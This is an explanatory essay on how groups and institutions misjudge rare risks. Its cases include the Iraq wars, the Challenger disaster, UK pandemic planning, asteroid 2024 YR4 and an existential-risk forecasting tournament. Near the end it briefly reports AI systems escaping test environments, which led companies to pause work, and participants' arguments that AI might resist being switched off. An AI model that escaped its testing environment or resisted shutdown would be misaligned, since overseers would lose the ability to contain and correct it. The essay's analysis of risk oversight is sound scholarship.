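Saunders compares the two Iraq wars because many of the advisers were the same. The elder Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. When he asked in October 1990 for a briefing on a possible attack, Cheney and Powell first questioned the plan closely at the Pentagon. Cheney concluded that attacking with the forces then in place would be very risky, and that the president had to understand this. After asking many questions of his own, Bush agreed that the military was not ready.

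On 5 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks what would happen after the war. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns. This seemed to satisfy Bush, and few questions followed. Powell was the one insider with the reputation to challenge the plan, but the administration had sidelined him early on. He got Bush to involve the United Nations, and Bush then had him present the case for war there.

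Groupthink is a poor explanation of this contrast. The 2003 team was full of rivalries, while the elder Bush's inner circle in 1991 was so friendly that Powell complained about it. If close ties were the main danger, the 1991 team should have done worse than the 2003 team.

Still, comparing two wars cannot isolate the effect of a president's experience. By 2003, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made doing nothing look more dangerous. Saunders also acknowledges that the advisers' biases are hard to separate from their hawkish aims. Officials may also have avoided asking about the occupation because the answers would have weakened the case for war. Much of the evidence on 2003 comes from books and interviews published after the occupation had gone badly, when witnesses had reason to blame someone else.

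Kennedy is an awkward case for the theory. Saunders classes him as an experienced president who kept the main role in foreign policy for himself, and calls the missile crisis an example of "centralized risk" because so much depended on one person. But Kennedy also approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. The theory can explain the difference between the invasion and the missile crisis only if he learned a great deal in office. That is possible, since Saunders notes that the younger Bush questioned his advisers much more by 2007, when he decided to send extra troops to Iraq.

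### Comparing many decisions

All these examples are famous because of how they ended. Suppose a historian finds that in eight of ten fiascos the leader announced a preference early. This would not explain the failures if leaders did the same in eight of ten successes. Hindsight is also a problem, because a historian who knows that a plan failed will notice every ignored warning, while ignored warnings about successful plans may be left out of the histories.

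Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tried to overcome these problems in 1987 by studying 19 international crises the United States had faced since the Second World War. They counted how many of seven faults each decision had, such as failing to consider alternatives or to work out the risks of the preferred one. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had turned out. Decisions with more faults tended to have worse results, with correlations of around 0.6. With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the link could be weak or very strong.

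The outcome could also have influenced the ratings, because the researchers took their evidence about each decision from historians who knew the result. The missile crisis shows how uncertain such ratings are. Herek and colleagues rated its decision-making highly, but in 1989 the political scientist David Welch argued from newer evidence that it had several of the faults on their list, a reassessment they rejected.

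Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined groupthink more directly in 1992. For each historical account of a government decision, they sorted 100 statements about group behaviour by how well they fitted the account. The symptoms Janis described were associated with poor procedures and faults in the group's organisation, but not reliably with close ties between members or a stressful situation.

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from 19 cases. The leader's style and the group's procedures were better predictors of how badly the group handled information than the pressure of the situation was. In a 2010 book covering 39 decisions by nine administrations, they again found that better processes went with better outcomes. These studies support Janis's practical advice more than his theory. They also cannot rule out that able leaders both run better meetings and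 make better choices.

A larger sample helps reduce the bias from selecting famous cases. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) is a later version of the research on presidential meetings described earlier. The researchers used every available record of the National Security Council from 1947 to 1988, whether or not anything memorable followed, and coded more than 2,500 decisions, from diplomatic cooperation to the use of force.

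The link between hawkish advisers and aggressive choices remained after the analysis controlled for how hawkish the president was. Presidents can still shape the advice they hear, as Lyndon Johnson did when he excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation in 1965. The study does not measure whether the decisions were good, and an aggressive choice is sometimes right.

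Judging the accuracy of officials' beliefs from such records is even harder. Friedman points out that the most important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and many of the judgements that matter most are secret.

### Stress and time

The historical studies found little sign that stress by itself ruins decisions, but laboratory experiments suggest some ways it can harm them. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Giora Keinan threatened students with electric shocks while they solved problems on a computer. The threat alone made them more likely to choose an answer before looking at all the options, and less systematic in searching the options.

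In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 sets of results, with 1,829 participants, on how stress affects choices made under uncertainty. On average, stress made people take slightly more risks and choose slightly worse, by 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed person would make riskier choices than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55% of the time. However, laboratory stress is mild, and the studies tested individuals rather than committees.

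In 1977, Peter Suedfeld and Tetlock looked for the same effect in real crises by comparing government statements from crises that led to war, such as that of 1914, with statements from crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Before the wars, leaders' statements acknowledged fewer points of view and made fewer connections between them. Pressure may have narrowed their thinking, but leaders who have decided to fight also have reason to speak more simply.

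Time may have mattered more than fear in the two Cuban decisions. In 1961, officials kept hearing that the invasion had to happen soon. Guatemala wanted the exiles out by the end of April, the rainy season was coming, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. Some of these deadlines were real, but they came largely from the people who wanted to go ahead, and they made further study look like a decision to cancel.

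In 1962, the US government kept its discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the committee had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. On the first day, the president and most of his advisers favoured an air strike, which supports his view. A warning of incoming nuclear missiles could leave a president only minutes, too little time for any of the procedures that Janis recommended for preventing groupthink.

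## How standing institutions assess rare disasters

A leader who has only minutes to decide must rely on estimates that others made beforehand. Governments employ permanent staff for this work, and unlike a crisis committee, they have years to gather evidence and check one another's reasoning. Their results vary widely. NASA, the US space agency, badly underestimated the risk of flying the space shuttle before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. British officials spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic but then faced a coronavirus pandemic instead. In February 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, and within a week they had almost ruled out an impact.

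None of these dangers threatened humanity's survival. But in each case specialists knew something important about a rare disaster, and an organisation had to turn that knowledge into an official estimate and then act on it.

### NASA's estimates before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed to contain hot gas. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The lowest estimate implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

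The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that it is unclear whether this means the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

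The shuttle's record could not show which estimate was right. All 24 earlier flights had brought their crews home. The chance of that was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it was management's 1 in 100,000, so the successes were less than 1.3 times as likely under management's figure. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If management had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

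But the engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The people with most to gain from a reliable engine gave the lower figures, although a few informal estimates can't establish a pattern. Feynman suggested that managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. During the inquiry, he had three Marshall engineers and their manager write down separate estimates for the engine. This took a few minutes and showed that people who worked together had estimates that differed by a factor of several hundred.

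### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The O-rings were not supposed to erode, but after several flights engineers found that hot gas had eaten into them. On one flight the damage reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because its design has failed even though it is still standing.

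Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the predicted value, so even an ordinary flight might do twice the expected damage. The rules for the engine's turbine blades had loosened in a similar way. A part could at first fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, reviewers set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although the last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100.

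The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers find unexpected damage, study it and judge the risk acceptable. When the next flight returns safely, they come to expect that damage, and slightly worse damage then seems only a little out of the ordinary. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules, and both engineers and managers approved each step. Feynman, by contrast, described realistic engineers working under deluded managers.

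On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the morning was below freezing. NASA's booster managers objected that Thiokol had approved earlier flights despite damaged seals, and that gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear about the dispute before the launch.

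Some of this resembles groupthink. In 1989, the psychologists James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer sorted statements from the official report on the Challenger disaster and found that more of them fitted Janis's theory than contradicted it. Vaughan disagreed because the 34 people on the call were spread across three sites and argued openly, unlike a close-knit group protecting its harmony. She put more weight on what they had learned from years of reviews, in which engineers who wanted to stop a flight had to prove with numbers that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had few numbers to support their worry about cold rubber.

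Better numbers were available. The official inquiry later counted seal damage on all four flights with seal temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. People on the call had mostly compared the damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern. A statistical analysis published in 1989 estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure in that morning's cold.

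If groupthink was to blame, a devil's advocate on the call might have helped, but if Vaughan is right, NASA needed reviewers who had not approved the earlier steps, and needed them years before. Her account has a hindsight problem, since engineers also come to accept many anomalies that never cause an accident. But it gained support in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* to a piece of insulating foam after years of treating foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

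NASA already had the right kind of reviewers for the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman saw no loosening of standards there, but managers had suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

### British pandemic planning

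British officials recognised the danger of a pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, its chair, Baroness Heather Hallett (2024), quotes a 2018 briefing that called pandemic influenza the government's highest risk. The briefing put the chance at 3% a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. That is about 26% over a decade.

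The mistake lay in how officials described the danger. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified assessment of national emergencies and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each group of risks, it chose one "reasonable worst-case scenario" to plan around. There were two for infectious disease:

| | Deaths in the UK | Cases |
|---|---|---|
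| Pandemic influenza (2019 assessment) | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease (2019 assessment) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Covid-19, official figures to 2023 | more than 225,000 | 22 million |

Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. For other new diseases, officials took as their model the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. In 2013, a committee of experts advised that a similar event was likely, but added that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" could be suggested beyond that. The official assessment nevertheless gave a figure of 200 deaths and left out the experts' uncertainty. Planners who read that figure had no reason to prepare for a coronavirus pandemic.

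The influenza scenario had a different fault. It left out anything the government might do to stop the disease spreading, so planners concentrated on coping with mass illness and death. The scenario for other diseases did assume that officials would trace patients' contacts, but only for a small outbreak. As a result, nobody planned to trace contacts on the scale of a pandemic.

Several documents repeated the same judgement. Scottish officials took the UK assessment and substituted Scotland's population figures, Wales relied on the UK version, and Northern Ireland followed its method. As in an information cascade, their agreement added no evidence. The UK assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, received nothing, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

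Hallett concludes that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received, that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and that ministers did not challenge them enough. Yet Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the assessment did too little to encourage prevention, and he raised this with officials twice more in 2014. No one was obliged to act on his objection. Outsiders first reviewed the assessment in 2021, when the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine it.

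Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff could not have planned for many pandemic scenarios, and that general capabilities could be adapted as events unfolded. She has a point about the workload, but planning for even one severe non-influenza pandemic would have shown which capabilities were missing. Hallett agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully ready for a pandemic of that size from an unknown pathogen.

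The report's ten recommendations include planning for a range of scenarios, holding national pandemic exercises at least every three years, and using outside "red teams" to challenge official advice. Hallett also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood. They still need to consider it to compare risks, but the old assessments left out any risk below a certain likelihood, which is a serious flaw for the worst dangers. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing all of Britain's roughly 67 million people amounts to 6,700 expected deaths a year, yet a cutoff could exclude it.

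Hallett's "most important" recommendation was an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess the state of planning. In January 2025 the government broadly agreed with her report but avoided committing to this body (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). By that summer, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) listed the recommendation for a simpler committee structure as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. The government held a national pandemic exercise that autumn. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress report from January, gives no date for the independent body and repeats that it depends on further consideration by the UK government.

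In November 2025, the inquiry published a second report, on decisions during the pandemic, with 19 more recommendations. The government responded on 25 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026), and has promised to track its progress on a dashboard. By 2026, ministers had reorganised their committees and rehearsed for a pandemic, but had not committed to the outside assessor that Hallett wanted most.

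### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Three centres calculate the chance that such objects will hit the Earth: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy. All three soon put the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%.

Institutions that track asteroids start from measurements of an asteroid's position, each slightly uncertain, and work out which orbits would fit them. They then calculate where gravity would take the asteroid on each orbit. The probability of impact is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, weighted by how well each fits the measurements. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long when it crosses the Earth's path, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about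 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If new measurements halve the line, the chance doubles to about 2.5% if the Earth is still on it and falls to zero otherwise.

The two outcomes are about equally likely, so on average the estimate doesn't move. A rising probability therefore isn't evidence that the earlier one was wrong. An honest estimate that starts at 2% should reach 20% at most one time in ten, because a fifth of the asteroids that reached 20% would hit, and only 2% should hit overall.

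| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| About 21 January | NASA 0.5%, ESA 0.99%, NEODyS 0.89% |
| 29 January | 1.3%, in a joint notification |
| 18 February | NASA 3.1%, ESA 2.8%, NEODyS 2.3% |
| 24 February | 0.004%, from all three |

The day after the estimated chance of impact peaked, measurements from a large telescope in Chile halved it (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). In under six months, 63 observing stations reported 504 observations (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). When the asteroid became too faint for all but the largest telescopes, observers coordinated to avoid duplication but kept some overlap so that nobody had to trust a single station.

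The three centres were not fully independent. They used the same observations, and when their figures diverged in January, their staff met to find out why. They compared how they weighted data and rejected outliers, and agreed that small differences were fine but that all three "should" cross 1% at the same time, according to Farnocchia's slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025). Since 1% was the threshold for an international warning, the agreement avoided a confusing public disagreement, but it also made their simultaneous announcement weaker evidence than three separate ones would have been.

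Later observations provided a better test of the calculated orbit than agreement among the centres. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid only half a standard deviation from its predicted position. The new measurements also ruled out a collision with the Moon, which until then had a probability of about 4%.

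Under rules written years earlier, the International Asteroid Warning Network must notify the United Nations when any object over 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of impact. It did so on 29 January, for the first time outside an exercise. NASA officials worried about causing alarm and asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. But the centres posted their probabilities online, so no official could have lowered them unnoticed.

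Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA's planetary defence office, calls the response a success but describes some weaknesses. Radar could probably have ruled out an impact within days, but the only instrument that could have done so after 30 December, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, had collapsed in 2020, and the US government had decided not to replace it. During the Los Angeles wildfires, NASA's calculations depended heavily on one man working from his home in Idaho. Engineers later calculated that a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid, and ideally deflect it, could in theory have launched in December 2025, but concluded that nobody could yet prepare one so quickly.

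The astronomers assessed the threat very well, but it disappeared before governments had to spend much money on it. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well governments would have chosen if the probability had stayed at 20%.

### Four conditions for a good estimate

| | Shuttle | British pandemic planning | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Damaged seals, which reviewers found reassuring | A pandemic every few decades, and occasional exercises | New observations almost every day |
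| Physical model | A rough curve fitted to scattered data | Good models of how a disease spreads, none of which disease comes next | Orbital mechanics |
| Independence of the assessor | Mostly NASA and its contractors | No outside review until 2021 | Three centres with their own methods but shared data |
| Cost of bad news | Delayed flights, perhaps less funding | Spending on something that may never happen | Small for the people doing the calculation |

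Three cases can't show which condition matters most, especially since the asteroid work met nearly all the conditions and the other two cases met few. The shuttle's software testers are a useful comparison because they worked for the same agency and under the same deadlines as the people who approved the seals. The testers were independent, had clear test results and maintained their standards. The asteroid office is also part of NASA, so the agency's culture alone can't explain the Challenger failure in 1986.

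Institutions get little feedback about engineered pandemics, and people sometimes hide what there is. Hallett notes that laboratory accidents and malicious releases are less likely to become public than natural outbreaks, and that countries have little incentive to report any outbreak because doing so can damage their economy and reputation. Epidemiologists can model how a given pathogen would spread, but not whether somebody will build it. Attackers, unlike asteroids, can also learn which scenario a government has prepared for and choose another.

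For nuclear war, the main feedback comes from false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. People can take this as proof that the safeguards work or as a warning that they nearly failed, as with an eroded seal on a shuttle that landed safely. Physicists can predict the effects of the explosions but not a leader's decision to launch. The armed forces hold most of the relevant records and keep many of them secret, partly because admitting a weakness could help an enemy.

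Developers of advanced AI get plenty of feedback about small failures, such as the escapes from test environments that led two companies to pause some of their work in 2026. But they have no theory comparable to orbital mechanics that would turn a test result into a probability of catastrophe. Without one, a company could come to treat each harmless failure as normal, much as NASA did with its shuttle seals. The companies do much of the testing themselves, outside testers need their permission to examine unreleased models, and a bad result may delay a product while competitors carry on.

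AI developers could still, like the astronomers, decide in advance which result triggers a warning and who must receive it. Several have published such thresholds. But a company that writes its own thresholds can relax them when a model is about to cross one, as NASA's reviewers did when the turbine blades cracked.

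## Whether debate brings forecasters closer on existential risk

When the three asteroid centres disagreed about 2024 YR4, new observations soon settled the question. People who disagree about whether AI or an engineered virus will wipe out humanity have no such measurements, so they mostly have to compare arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out how much that helps. It brought superforecasters and domain experts together for four months and offered them prizes for good arguments, but few of them changed their minds.

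### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts, swaps the two numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

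The experts worked in universities, think tanks and industry on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. About 500 people applied, and analysts checked their publications and work histories. The experts who took part were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk.

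Karger told 80,000 Hours that self-selection could have affected both groups. Three superforecasters turned the tournament down because they thought the dangers negligible, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Among the experts, the most worried may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Each team also wrote a document giving the best case for its median forecast, the reasons someone might go higher or lower, and the points it could not resolve.

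Participants had to estimate the main existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress. The institute set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It also gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. These prizes gave participants a reason to argue well, although teammates may vote for arguments they already agree with, especially when everyone on the team is the same kind of participant.

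### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Because a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, the institute used reciprocal scoring for the questions about 2050 and 2100. This method rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed it for such tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. In their version, the organisers randomly divide strong forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgements.

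Two teams might estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, without seeing each other's work. Members of the first team predict the second team's median, which turns out to be 2%. One member who predicted 3% was off by one percentage point, and a colleague who predicted 10% was off by eight, so under a squared penalty the colleague's penalty is 64 times as large. The organisers can give them both their scores within days.

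The method is meant to reward honest forecasts. If forecasters expect the other team to study the same evidence as carefully as they do, their best guess about its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. But they could also do well by colluding, or by all settling on an easy answer such as 50%. The organisers have to prevent this by keeping the teams apart and choosing members who can expect one another to work hard. Karger gave the example of predicting a random New Yorker's answer on a complicated subject, where 50% might well be the best guess.

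The method rewards forecasters for matching the other team's estimate, so a forecaster with information the others lack has a reason to misreport. Someone who has good evidence for an estimate of 10%, but expects the other team to overlook it and say 2%, scores best by writing 2%. If both teams make the same error, the method rewards them for it. Karger and colleagues therefore call it a "silver standard", with real outcomes as the gold standard, and want people to trust it only where it proves useful.

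In a test of reciprocal scoring, three groups of 500 members of the public answered short-range questions. One group got no reward for accuracy, one was rewarded for being close to the truth, and one was rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unrewarded one. This suggests that reciprocal scoring can make people try as hard as scoring against the truth does. The test doesn't show that superforecasters' predictions are a good target on questions about 2100.

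In the tournament, participants gave their own view on each long-range question and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only these predictions earned rewards. The institute's main published figures are medians of participants' own views, so nobody stood to gain money directly by getting them right.

### What the two groups expected

The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for nearly every danger. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

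| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

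The two groups agreed in the last row, where a long natural record gives forecasters a base rate to start from, but disagreed about dangers that have no such record. Their agreement counts against the idea that the experts were simply bad at small probabilities and overestimated everything.

However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. This may be reasonable, since AI could make both dangers worse. Or each participant may have had a general view of how fragile civilisation is and applied it to every question. Karger said the tournament's results can't show which explanation is right.

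Individual estimates also differed enormously, which the medians don't show. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, with a few participants left out.

The groups disagreed less about what AI will be able to do than about the effects it would have. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a list of many abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

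In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. These medians cover only the people who answered the survey, which defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after such AI exists.

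Participants with low estimates of the risk thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous AI systems or keep them away from critical infrastructure. Those with high estimates replied that AI systems might resist being switched off, that competition would push people to hand over control, and that only one attempt would have to succeed.

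Despite all this, the two groups often made similar choices. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They may have favoured AI in the other cases because they thought it was neglected compared with other dangers.

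Other decisions do depend on whose estimates are right. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. His results depend heavily on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'.

### Why so few minds changed

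Karger described persuasion in the tournament as "largely a wash", but the estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were one of the exceptions. The AI experts' median fell from 6% before any discussion to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, entirely because the experts lowered their estimate. Their final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

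Even that may not have been the result of persuasion. Karger noted that the public was paying more attention to AI safety at the time, which may have reassured some experts. About 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Dropout can move a median without anybody changing their mind. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%, and if the two most worried leave, it falls to 2%. Karger doubted that dropout had much effect on the final figures, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

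It is odd that such a long debate brought the two sides so little closer. If a careful forecaster who says 0.5% learns that thirty specialists say 6%, each side's figure is evidence the other should consider. Both sides can reasonably keep their original estimates only if each has grounds to think the other less reliable, or already knew what the other believed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the result is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views. People can do this more freely when the forecast date is too distant for the outcome to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. Those believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

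This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't exclude others. Someone who expects AI progress to follow an exponential curve will honestly make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100, because such a curve looks nearly flat at first. It is harder to explain in this way why forecasters overestimate how many people agree with them, but a forecaster can misjudge opinion and still be right about AI. Sceptics can also look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

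Some participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited over a week for replies, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. They also thought many of the others' notes were hastily written, and they gradually lost motivation. Another never had a really productive exchange in a comment thread and kept wishing for calls. Someone else wondered whether putting people in teams of superforecasters and experts had encouraged tribal stubbornness.

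Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found that their quality varied widely. In some, a participant revised their forecast after another pointed out a fact they had forgotten. In others, an expert would cite the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion, and neither could take the argument any further.

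The institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. This suggests that fatigue was not the main reason forecasters failed to converge, and that more effort alone would not have been enough. But the complaints about the format could still be right, because even active participation in a slow comment thread is a poor substitute for an hour's conversation.

Because so many experts dropped out, Karger used surveys instead of months of debate in a later study of nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and last surveyed them about AI harms in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

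### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (That total appears to count a question separately for each date it covered.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

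Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. Effort may explain some of this gap, since the public answered a survey while the participants had months to think.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This gain is more than five times the gap in accuracy between the groups, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which kind of forecaster the institute asked. The gain came from statistical aggregation, which did not require participants to persuade one another.

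Yet individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple rules do well on such questions. The same rules would be useless for forecasting extinction, because a prediction of no change is right every year until extinction happens.

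Change was slow in most areas, but AI progressed quickly. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. These tests covered competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). Another question was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

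| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so the true figure must be much lower.

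In climate technology, the experts' greater optimism about progress made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject, and a government that wanted advice about AI in particular would have done better to ask the AI experts.

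The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-range forecasts and found correlations close to zero for every risk it examined. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The results on the resolved questions therefore do not show that the AI experts are right about extinction.

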